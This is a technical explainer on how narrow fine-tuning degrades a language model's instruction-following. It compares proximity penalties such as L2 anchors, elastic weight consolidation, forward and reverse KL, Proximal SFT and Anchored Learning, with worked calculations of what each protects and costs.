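# Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its base model: what it protects and what it costs

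## Fine-tuning and the loss of instruction-following

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. A company might fine-tune a general assistant on its own support tickets, or a researcher might use a few thousand solved puzzles. The model normally improves at the task, but it can get worse at things the examples didn't cover, including following instructions. One proposed remedy is to add a proximity penalty to the training objective, a term that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Here, "base model" means that starting point, even if it has already been trained to follow instructions.

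### What fine-tuning optimises

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by choosing one, appending it and repeating the calculation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

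The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Pretraining sets these probabilities by next-token prediction on a very large body of text. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out that this mainly trains a model to produce plausible continuations, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore turn the pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and responses, sometimes with further training on human feedback. People who want a specialised model usually start from one of these assistants.

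Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to specialise it. Each training example consists of a prompt x and a demonstrated response y, and the loss on that example is minus the log-probability of the response:

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

With natural logarithms, a demonstrated response to which the model gives probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. At probability 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples. The loss is computed only on prompts in the training set, so it does not change when the model's behaviour changes on other prompts. It also favours the demonstrator's wording over other correct wordings. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 2 + 2, for which "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct responses. If the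 demonstrator always wrote "4", SFT moves probability to "4" from the other two.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses. The model samples several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. In the notation of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), each sampled response contributes −A · log π(y | x) to the loss, where A is its reward relative to the other rewards for the same prompt. If the reward depends only on correctness, "four" gets the same reward as "4", so the model can keep its original wording.

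### Forgetting after a narrow run

Forgetting is the loss, through fine-tuning, of abilities that the base model had. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small assistant with about three billion parameters, on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs drawn from recent biomedical articles. After 300 training steps, the model's accuracy on test questions about those articles had risen by 21 percentage points, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, had fallen from 71% to 9%. One IFEval task is to write a letter, all in lowercase, asking a friend to vote. The base model wrote a lowercase letter of 155 words. The fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", with a capital P.

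The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the base models' usual answers to general instructions. Across three models and two subject areas, Shi and colleagues found that the median response to IFEval prompts fell from 190 words to 20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, but the researchers scored that test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything. Missed word counts explain little of the decline in instruction-following. The pass rate fell by 11 points on length instructions, but by 55 or more on instructions about format, required openings and endings, and combinations of constraints. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same shortening in another model, Qwen3-4B, whose average IFEval response fell from 1,721 characters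 to 572 after standard SFT.

It is not obvious that biomedical facts should affect letter-writing at all. The connection is that all prompts pass through the same weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out what follows in a minimal model of memory, in which each fact links a key (its subject) to a value (its answer) and all keys have a component in common, of strength α. When training on new facts begins, the internal state for every old fact moves at a rate of roughly

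−α × (average error on the new facts)

Narrow data do damage because the new answers all lie in one region, so their errors point in the same direction and shift every old state toward that region. When the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors point in different directions and largely cancel in the average. Shi and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their own case, that the training pairs share a terse, direct style and the shift toward it spreads to all the model's replies to users.

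An ability that disappears in this way may still be present in the weights. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two sets of invented biographies and then on new ones that overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered before declining for good, although training never showed those biographies again, so the collapse cannot have erased the facts that returned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar gap in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. Until then, putting French back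 into the training data restored it immediately. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argued that many drops in performance reflect a disrupted link between a task and the knowledge it draws on, and that the earliest steps of training on a new task can cause the disruption. Forgetting therefore often means that a model has stopped doing something it is still able to do. This doesn't help a user who wanted a lowercase letter, but it gives some reason to hope that a modest change in training could prevent the loss.

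Training few parameters offers less protection than one might expect. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices alongside some of the large ones, but the product of each pair is added to a large matrix and can change every entry in it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Riemer, Miehling and colleagues used LoRA with only 1,000 examples per task and trainable parameters amounting to less than 0.5% of the model. Their models still lost between 9.3 and 20.9 points, depending on size, on the average of six general benchmarks that included IFEval.

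Narrow fine-tuning does not always weaken instruction-following. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's IFEval score barely changed, from 0.854 to 0.856, after SFT on 42,000 examples of a cyber-harm classification task with one-token answers. Answers can't be shorter than one token, so short training answers alone cannot be enough to cause the collapse that Shi and colleagues observed.

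### Two abilities under one name

Researchers use "instruction-following" for two different things, and much confusion about remedies comes from running them together.

Even without narrow fine-tuning, a model may fail to follow a changed instruction in a familiar task. Farajidizaji and Raina tested general-purpose assistants by giving them the same items under two instructions. The ordinary instruction asked for the correct option, the true sentiment of a text or the answer to a sum. The conflicting one asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer. They took the items a model got right under the ordinary instruction and counted how often it repeated its answer under the conflicting one. On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did so about 96% of the time, compared with about 4% for the 27-billion-parameter version.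 Narrow fine-tuning can worsen the problem, because if every training prompt contains the same instruction, a model can reach the same low loss whether or not it uses that instruction.

The other is the ability to follow arbitrary instructions on arbitrary subjects, which IFEval measures. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, assembled 541 prompts from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as writing at least a given number of words, wrapping the whole output in JSON (a data format), using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase. A prompt may contain several such instructions, and under the stricter way of counting, the response must satisfy all of them to pass. A response that ends with the required phrase in bold fails a literal comparison because of the asterisks that mark the bold. Zhou and colleagues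 therefore also report a looser score, which repeats the check after removing such marks and the first or last line of the response. This score passes some real failures, since deleting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

A model could lose either ability and keep the other. For example, a model trained on puzzles might keep answering "up" when the prompt tells it to write "1", but still write a letter entirely in lowercase when asked. Its IFEval score would not show this failure.

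### Three kinds of test

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid, makes it easy to separate the relevant tests. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models only on 6×6 grids with one box, using prompts that called the four moves up, down, left and right.

In-distribution accuracy is the success rate on new puzzles of this kind, with different layouts but the same grid size, number of boxes and move names.

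An instruction variant changes how the prompt defines the task without changing the puzzle's difficulty. In one version of Sokoban, the prompt defines 1 as up, 2 as down, 3 as left and 4 as right. Another version uses the letters A to D, and a third uses an arbitrary mixture of symbols. A model that plays well and follows the prompt should do equally well on these variants. After ordinary SFT on answers alone, Lin and colleagues' models had success rates above 90% in distribution but 0% with the new action names.

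A harder variant keeps the original names but uses a 10×10 grid, a second box, or both. Failure on this variant indicates that what the model learned from small puzzles does not generalize to larger ones, not that the model is disobeying instructions. A remedy for forgetting may well raise one of these three scores and lower another, and IFEval scores may change independently of all three.

### The argument for a proximity penalty

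The case for keeping a fine-tuned model close to its base model comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Narrow fine-tuning moves a model further than the task requires.
2. That excess movement is what damages instruction-following.
3. A proximity penalty removes the excess and leaves the movement that the task needs.

Therefore, training with a penalty protects instruction-following at little cost to the task.

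Excess movement is possible because most tasks have many solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues use a toy task in which a network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, and so is any way of dividing the probability among them. Some of these solutions are close to what the base model already does, and others are far from it. SFT trains the model toward whichever solution the labels specify, which Shenfeld and colleagues say can be "arbitrarily far from the base model". Lin and colleagues describe a similar common criticism of SFT, that it causes unnecessary drift when the training data are narrow.

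A model could in principle move far from its base without losing any abilities, so the link between excess movement and damage needs its own support. Shenfeld and colleagues found empirically that the further the fine-tuned policy is from the base policy on the new task's prompts, the more the model forgets elsewhere. Liang and colleagues propose a mechanism and prove it in a simple classifier. Its possible outputs fall into two classes, right and wrong for a given prompt, with several styles of expression in each. SFT and RL push the weights that separate the classes in the same direction, but SFT also fits the demonstrator's stylistic preferences. The classifier outputs the highest-scoring expression, so a strongly favoured style in the wrong class can beat every expression in the right one. Under stated conditions, including that the demonstrator's preference is stronger in one class than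 in the other, SFT produces errors on a previously mastered task even though every demonstration was correct, while RL produces none.

The premise about the penalty itself concerns a modified loss:

total loss = −log π(y | x) + λ × (distance from the base model)

The number λ is the penalty weight. At zero the formula is ordinary SFT, and at a very large value the model stays where it started and learns nothing. The hope is that an intermediate value will prevent changes that do little to lower the SFT loss, such as a change of style with no bearing on correctness, because they would raise the penalty by more than they lower the loss. Changes that the task requires should lower the loss by more than they raise the penalty. Riemer and colleagues describe the penalty as a prior belief that the base model is the most likely one, which the new examples have to outweigh, and they argue that the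 penalty, already common in RL, should be widely used in SFT. Lin and colleagues start from much the same hypothesis, that limiting the drift should preserve broad competence while the model learns the patterns of the task.

"Instruction-following" can mean obeying general instructions or handling renamed moves, so the argument makes two claims, and either could hold without the other. "Little cost" is also vague until someone measures accuracy both in-distribution and on the harder variants. The following sections test the premises, starting with the meaning of "close", which all the premises depend on.

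## What "close to the base model" can mean

A proximity penalty depends on a measure of how far the tuned model has moved. Researchers compute this distance either from the models' weights or from the probabilities the models assign to responses, and a model can be close to its base by one measure and far from it by another. They also have to choose which prompts to compare the models on and which model to compare the tuned model with.

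### Distance between weights

Write θᵢ for one weight of the tuned model and θᵢ⁰ for the same weight in the base model. The L2 anchor adds up the squared changes:

L2 anchor = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Anchoring the weights to the base resembles weight decay, a routine part of training that penalises Σᵢ θᵢ² and so draws the weights toward zero instead. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) compared the two in image networks and found the anchor much more effective for fine-tuning. With LoRA, weight decay on the adapter also draws the model back toward its base, because an adapter whose matrices are all zero leaves the base model unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses weight decay in this way for LoRA, and an anchor to the pretrained weights for full fine-tuning.

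The L2 anchor penalizes changes to all weights equally. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum whether or not the model's outputs depend on that weight. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed order. Under plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much more of the old skill, but it kept the network from learning the next task properly.

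Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), multiplies each squared change by an estimate Fᵢ of how much the weight matters to the old tasks:

EWC penalty = Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this to tying each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. Moving a weight with Fᵢ = 100 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with Fᵢ = 1 by 1. With this penalty, the network could learn new tasks on the shuffled digits without losing the old ones.

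The number Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The definition, as given by van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, is an average over old prompts x and over outputs y that the old model itself would produce:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

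One can estimate Fᵢ by sampling an output from the old model on an old prompt, computing how fast the log-probability of that output changes as weight i changes, and squaring the result. If this rate is zero for every prompt and output, Fᵢ is zero and the weight can move any distance without penalty.

That freedom is safe only to the extent that the estimate of each weight's importance is accurate. Fisher information describes tiny changes around the old weights, so a weight that has no effect at first may matter after a large move. EWC also keeps a single number per weight and ignores how weights act in combination. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the estimate by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values hurt the score less than noise spread evenly, so the values track importance. But noise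 restricted to changes that the Fisher matrix predicted would have no effect was no less harmful than noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. The researchers concluded that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

The penalty's effect also depends on how the Fisher values are calculated. In a sequence of image-classification tasks, van de Ven obtained 84.9% final accuracy with an exact calculation, 83.4% with a shortcut that popular software libraries use, and 69.5% with no penalty. On an easier sequence, the shortcut needed a penalty weight λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation. A value of λ copied from another paper may therefore have a very different effect if the Fisher values are calculated differently. The exact calculation requires a separate gradient for every possible output, which is impractical for a language model that chooses among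 tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

### Distance between output probabilities

KL divergence compares what the models would do, whatever their weights. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and averages it, and the two versions differ in whose probabilities do the averaging:

forward KL = KL(base‖tuned) = Σ_y π_base(y | x) · log [π_base(y | x) / π(y | x)]

reverse KL = KL(tuned‖base) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

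Both are zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and fine-tuning has moved most of the probability from A to C:

| Response | Base | Tuned | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.60 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.04 | 4.05 |
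| Total | | | 2.61 | 3.88 |

Nearly all of the forward KL comes from A, the base model's most common response, which the tuned model almost never gives. The reverse KL comes almost entirely from C, the tuned model's most common response, which the base model almost never gives.

The two versions therefore permit different changes. Suppose again that the question is 2 + 2, and the base model gives "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" one third of the probability each. If fine-tuning moves all the probability to "4", the reverse KL rises to log 3, about 1.10 nats, which is its maximum here. The forward KL grows without limit as the other two wordings approach zero probability. A reverse-KL penalty thus discourages narrowing to one of the base model's existing responses only modestly. Now suppose that the base model gives some response once in a million times, and the tuned model gives it half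 the time, with the probability of everything else halved. The forward KL is about 0.69 nats, and would be about the same if the base model gave the response even more rarely. The reverse KL is about 6.2 nats, and increases as the response becomes rarer in the base model. A forward-KL penalty thus allows new behaviour as long as the old behaviour keeps a fair share of the probability.

A response usually has many tokens, so the penalty in practice is a sum over positions. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) gives the usual form, with reverse KL at each position t:

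penalty = λ × Σₜ KL(π(· | x₀ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x₀ … xₜ₋₁))

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. The text before each position comes from the training example, so this quantity differs from the reverse KL between whole responses, which averages over text the tuned model writes itself. If the tuned model departs from the training example at the third word, the penalty contains no term for what it writes after that.

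### How weights and outputs come apart

A small change in the weights can greatly change the outputs. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens based on the difference in their scores, and the first token has a probability of 0.90. One weight, multiplied by an internal signal of size 50, contributes to this difference. Lowering the weight by 0.1 lowers the score difference by 5, which divides the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The probability of the first token falls to about 0.06, while the L2 anchor rises by only 0.01. If the internal signal had been zero on every prompt, moving the same weight by 10 would have raised the anchor by 100 without changing the outputs.

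A large distance between weights also doesn't imply different behaviour. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) gives an example from image networks. Reordering the filters in a layer and making the matching changes in the adjacent layers changes many weights, but the network still computes exactly the same function. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) warned that a change in the weights may be a poor proxy for a change in the function, and proposed preventing forgetting by limiting the change in the function directly.

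For small changes, there is a bridge between the two kinds of distance. Riemer and colleagues use a standard approximation, in which Δᵢ is the change in weight i and Fᵢⱼ an entry of the full Fisher matrix. With the usual factor of one half, it reads:

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ

Dropping every term in which i and j differ, and multiplying by λ, gives the EWC penalty. EWC is therefore a local substitute for a KL penalty on the old prompts, and it takes little compute. The approximation does not distinguish forward from reverse KL, since the two agree for small enough changes. The change in the three-response example is not small, and there the two differ by more than a nat. Experiments are needed to determine which distance best predicts forgetting.

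### Which prompts the comparison uses

Each formula for KL contains a prompt x, and the penalty averages over some collection of prompts. In the objective that Riemer and colleagues use, the collection is the new task's own training set. These are also the prompts on which the developer wants the model to change. For the model fine-tuned on biomedical questions, such a penalty would compare the tuned and base models on biomedical questions, but not on a request to write a letter in lowercase. It could protect the model's response to that request only indirectly, through the weights that all prompts share. That is plausible, but the formula does not guarantee it.

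The Fisher matrix depends on the choice of prompts in the same way, and EWC requires prompts from the original training data. Developers who fine-tune a published language model rarely have that data, so they need a substitute. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, used the Pile, a large public collection of text. They first trained a LoRA adapter on it and recorded how much each weight's change contributed to reducing the loss. Then they fine-tuned on a specialised subject with an anchor that was stronger for the weights that had contributed more.

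Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, also use general text, but they measure changes in a layer's output rather than in the weights or the model's final output. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the layer's weight matrix, they estimate forgetting as the average of ‖ΔW x‖², the squared change in the layer's output, where x is now the layer's input when the model processes general text. This estimate requires only statistics of the layer's inputs, with no labels or model answers. A KL penalty can also use general prompts, but that option belongs with replay because it brings general data into training.

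### References that move during training

So far the reference has been the base model, fixed for the whole run. Two recent methods replace it with one that is updated during training, which changes what "close" means.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapted a device from RL that limits each update relative to a recent copy of the model. For every token in a demonstration, their method computes a ratio:

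r = (token's probability under the current model) / (token's probability under the saved copy)

Training then raises the average of min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The lower end never has an effect because every demonstrated token counts as correct, so the expression simplifies to min(r, 1 + ε).

Consider a token to which the saved copy gives probability 0.01, with ε = 0.28, the value in the main experiments.

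1. At the start, the current model and the copy are identical, so r = 1. The token pushes the weights exactly as it would in ordinary SFT.
2. As the token's probability rises, so does r. Above 0.0128, r exceeds 1.28 and the expression stays at 1.28 however much further the probability rises. The token's gradient is now zero, so it no longer affects the update.
3. After a few steps, the method saves a new copy. The ratio returns to 1 and the ceiling moves up to 0.0164.

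If the token's probability stopped at the ceiling in every round, it would reach 0.90 in the nineteenth round. Updates driven by other tokens can push the probability past the ceiling, and no term in the objective pulls it back. Zhu and colleagues found that the clipped tokens were mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark the long style of reasoning in their demonstrations. The method slows the adoption of that style but doesn't limit how far the model can move from its base. If the saved copy never changes, the ceiling does become a limit relative to the base, but the model learns less. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the fixed version scored 13.0, against 19.4 with a new copy every eight steps.

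Anchored Learning, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, sets a series of nearby targets instead. It starts with an ordinary SFT run and freezes the resulting model. Training then begins again from the base model. In each round, the method forms an anchor by mixing the current model's probabilities with those of the frozen SFT model:

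anchor = (1 − α) × current + α × SFT

The current model then trains on the task's data to match the anchor, by minimising KL(anchor‖current), and the next round makes a new anchor from the result. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and a response has probability 0.01 under the base model and 0.90 under the SFT model. If the model matches every anchor exactly, the response's probability rises to 0.455 after one round, 0.68 after two and 0.87 after five. The default version mixes the scores behind the probabilities, which amounts to a geometric average, but the probability rises in a similar way.

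Wang and colleagues prove that each probability-mixed anchor is a limited step away:

KL(anchor‖current) ≤ α × KL(SFT‖current)

They also prove that, with exact matching, the model converges to the frozen SFT model, whose forgetting the method is supposed to avoid. After five rounds at α = 0.5, the base model's share of the mixture is 1/32. So the anchor does not hold the model to its base, despite its name. If general abilities survive, there must be another reason. Training may stop before the model has matched the SFT model, or the gradual route may end at different weights. The matching takes place only on the task's data, so two models could agree there and still respond differently to other requests, such as one for a letter.

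### Which model is the reference

A penalty preserves what the reference model does, good or bad. A result in Shi's doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), shows how much this matters. Shi fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,030 example instructions and responses, with and without a reverse-KL penalty. The thesis reports each model's average over 18 standard language benchmarks and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4 Turbo chooses the model's answers to open-ended requests over GPT-4's.

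| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 18 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.01 | 49.32 |
| SFT on LIMA | 2.58 | 48.79 |
| SFT on LIMA with KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.06 | 49.26 |

Shi concluded that the penalty reduces losses on the standard benchmarks but harms instruction-following. This is weaker evidence against a penalty than it appears, because the model before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Base, was only pretrained and had practically no instruction-following to preserve (its AlpacaEval score was 0.01). The LIMA examples were meant to teach that ability, but the penalty held the model to a reference that lacked it, and both scores ended up close to the reference's. The same pattern appeared with a second dataset of about 9,000 examples, where the penalty lowered AlpacaEval from 2.28 to 0.04 and raised the benchmark average from 45.54 to 49.31.

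We can therefore learn little from the experiment about fine-tuning an assistant on a narrow task while penalising distance from that assistant. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 6.48 on the same test, so a penalty toward that model would at least have had some ability to preserve. Shi's result does show that a strong penalty can block the learning of a new skill almost completely. The effect depends heavily on the penalty's strength. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, the paper behind this chapter of the thesis, a penalty weight of 0.01 left AlpacaEval at 2.58 and a weight of 0.1 gave 2.44. Neither improved the benchmark average by more than a few hundredths of a point. The paper reports no results for weights between 0.1 and 1, where any useful compromise would have to be.

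The reference can differ from the starting point. Song and colleagues, for instance, anchor their weights to the values reached after the preliminary training on the Pile rather than to those of the published model.

### Few trainable parameters do not mean a short distance

LoRA trains relatively few parameters, which limits the form of the change to the model but not its size, so it does not by itself keep the model close to the base. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest possible adapter is one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, and their product can change all 16.8 million entries. Doubling every number in the adapter quadruples the change to the matrix, and LoRA sets no upper limit on that change. A higher rank, meaning more of these column and row pairs, allows more varied changes, but even a single pair can produce a large one.

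The amount of forgetting therefore depends on the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune copies of the same model on eight different tasks, then tested each copy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. How much mathematical ability the copies lost varied markedly from task to task. They compared LoRA with a stricter method that splits every weight matrix into simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and trains only the strengths. Copies trained this way kept their mathematical ability much more consistently but did worse on the new tasks.

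A weight penalty doesn't always stop a LoRA adapter from acquiring behaviour that nobody intended. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* is about student models that pick up a teacher model's bias, for example toward cats, from training data with no apparent connection to it. With 10,000 examples, an adapter of rank 256 barely acquired the bias. When the experimenters added an L1 or L2 penalty (L1 penalises absolute rather than squared sizes), an adapter of the same rank acquired it about as strongly as an unpenalised adapter of rank 8, or more strongly. They tuned the penalty's strength at each rank, so the result doesn't show that every penalty would have this effect.

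### What a penalty costs to compute

The L2 anchor takes little computation because the base model doesn't have to process any text, though in full fine-tuning it needs a stored copy of the base weights. EWC also stores an importance value for every weight, and these values have to be calculated first. For GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, Song and colleagues report that the Fisher matrix that EWC uses takes 22 hours to compute on an A800, a data-centre graphics processor, and 23 gigabytes to store. They report that their own importance scores take about a twentieth of the time and 10–15% of the storage.

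A KL penalty requires the base model's probabilities for every training example. An ordinary training step runs a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to compute the gradients. The penalty adds a forward pass through the base model. Riemer and colleagues assume that forward and backward passes take equal computation, so the total rises from two passes to three, or 1.5 times as much. On the more common estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the factor is about 1.33. With full fine-tuning, the penalty also requires keeping two complete models in memory.

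LoRA avoids the extra memory for a second model, because the frozen base weights are already loaded and switching off the adapter gives the reference. Riemer and colleagues also expect little extra computation, but this is harder to accept, because once the adapter has changed the output of one layer, every later layer receives a different input, so the two forward passes can share little computation. A developer could instead run the base model over the training set once and store its output probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, this takes 64 kilobytes for each token of text, or 64 gigabytes for a million tokens.

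Proximal SFT needs its saved copy only for the probability of each demonstrated token, but it must recompute these probabilities whenever it saves a new copy. Anchored Learning needs more training time and memory, typically 1.5 to 2 times as much as standard SFT according to Wang and colleagues. It also needs a finished SFT model before it can begin.

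## How a penalty limits what the model can learn

A penalty also reduces accuracy, because the model that minimises the penalised training loss gives the demonstrated answers less probability than a model trained with ordinary SFT would. In simple cases, a short calculation shows the size of the difference.

Suppose the answer to a puzzle depends on a single token. The base model gives the correct token probability q = 0.01, gives one wrong token 0.90, and spreads the other 0.09 over the rest of the vocabulary. Every training example has the correct token, so SFT without a penalty would push its probability toward 1. Assume for now that training can set the probabilities at this position freely, with no side effects elsewhere.

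### One decisive token

With a forward-KL penalty, the loss at this token is

−log π(correct) + λ × Σ_y π_base(y) · log [π_base(y) / π(y)]

Training cannot change π_base, so the only part of the penalty that matters is −λ Σ_y π_base(y) · log π(y), which has the same form as the SFT loss. The penalty therefore works like additional training data: for every demonstrated token, it adds λ tokens drawn from the base model. The probabilities that best fit such a mixture are its own frequencies:

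π = (data + λ · base) / (1 + λ)

Here "data" is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. At λ = 0.1, the correct token gets a probability of (1 + 0.1 × 0.01) / 1.1 = 0.910.

With reverse KL, let p be the probability that the tuned model gives the correct token. The penalty is smallest when the other tokens share the remaining 1 − p in the same proportions as in the base model, so the loss depends on p alone:

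−log p + λ × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

1/p = λ × (logit p − logit q)

where logit p is log[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. This equation has no neat solution for p, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| λ | Forward KL: correct | Forward KL: wrong | Reverse KL: correct | Reverse KL: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.043 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
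| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.082 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.454 | 0.497 |

("Wrong" is the token that the base model preferred.)

When the penalty weight λ is small, forward KL causes a larger error than reverse KL. Under forward KL, the fine-tuned model keeps a share λ/(1 + λ) of its probability on whatever the base model would have written, so the error is roughly proportional to λ. Under reverse KL, the error for small λ is about exp(−1/λ) × (1 − q)/q. This is negligible at λ = 0.05 but grows very quickly, and by λ = 0.5 it is larger than the error under forward KL.

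The effect of the penalty also depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives the correct answer until λ reaches about 1.12 with forward KL, but only until about 0.47 with reverse KL. At λ = 0.5, a model trained with reverse KL therefore always answers this puzzle wrongly under greedy decoding, even though training has made the correct token 45 times as probable. A model trained with forward KL at the same weight is always right under greedy decoding, but a sampled token is wrong a third of the time.

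### Several decisive tokens

In SFT the penalty is a sum over positions in the demonstration, so the same calculation applies at each position. If a solution contains n decisive tokens, all of which must be right, and the model samples each correctly with probability p, the chance of a correct solution is pⁿ. With forward KL at λ = 0.1, this is 0.62 for five tokens, 0.39 for ten and 0.15 for twenty. With reverse KL, the chance for ten tokens is 0.96 at λ = 0.1 but below 0.001 at λ = 0.5. Under greedy decoding, forward KL at λ = 0.1 would not reduce accuracy, so whether the penalty appears harmful could depend on whether the evaluation uses sampling or greedy decoding.

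Most tokens in a solution are not decisive. Where the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, forward KL at λ = 0.1 still allows it to rise to 0.999. The penalty hinders learning almost exclusively at the few positions where the base model is wrong.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) observed such positions in a small model in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* They trained GPT-2 (85 million parameters) to add numbers of up to N digits while writing out its working, then used RL on numbers one or two digits longer. Many failures came from a few tokens where the model had to copy the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. The model never recovered from a mistake at one of these tokens. For N = 7, the researchers tracked two of these tokens during RL. Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice often rose and then fell back to its starting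 level, which they think the penalty probably caused.

Despite their paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues keep the penalty. They weight it at each token by how certain the base model is, so the fine-tuned model can move more freely where the base model is less certain. With this change, the probabilities of the right choices rose and stayed high, and the model became clearly more accurate. The change would help less with the puzzle above, in which the base model is confident and wrong, and they say that it does not deal with overconfidence.

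### The L2 anchor

The L2 anchor acts on weights, so its cost depends on how sensitive the task loss is to each of them. Near its minimum, the loss as a function of a single weight is roughly a parabola, ½h(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value for the task and h is the curvature. Adding the anchor λ(θ − θ⁰)² and setting the derivative to zero gives

θ − θ⁰ = [h / (h + 2λ)] × (θ* − θ⁰)

The weight moves only the fraction h/(h + 2λ) of the way from its base value to its best value, where h is the curvature of the training loss for that weight and λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.5, a weight with curvature 10 moves 91% of the way and a weight with curvature 0.1 moves 9%. Because the training loss is an average over examples, a weight that matters to one example in a hundred has about a hundredth of the curvature it would have if it mattered as much to all of them. The penalty therefore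 interferes most with skills that few training examples require.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound on how far the weights can move when the loss is a squared error. The bound grows in proportion to training time without a penalty, but with one it levels off at a constant divided by λ, the penalty's strength. They warn that a large λ confines the model to a small region around its starting point and may hurt performance on the task.

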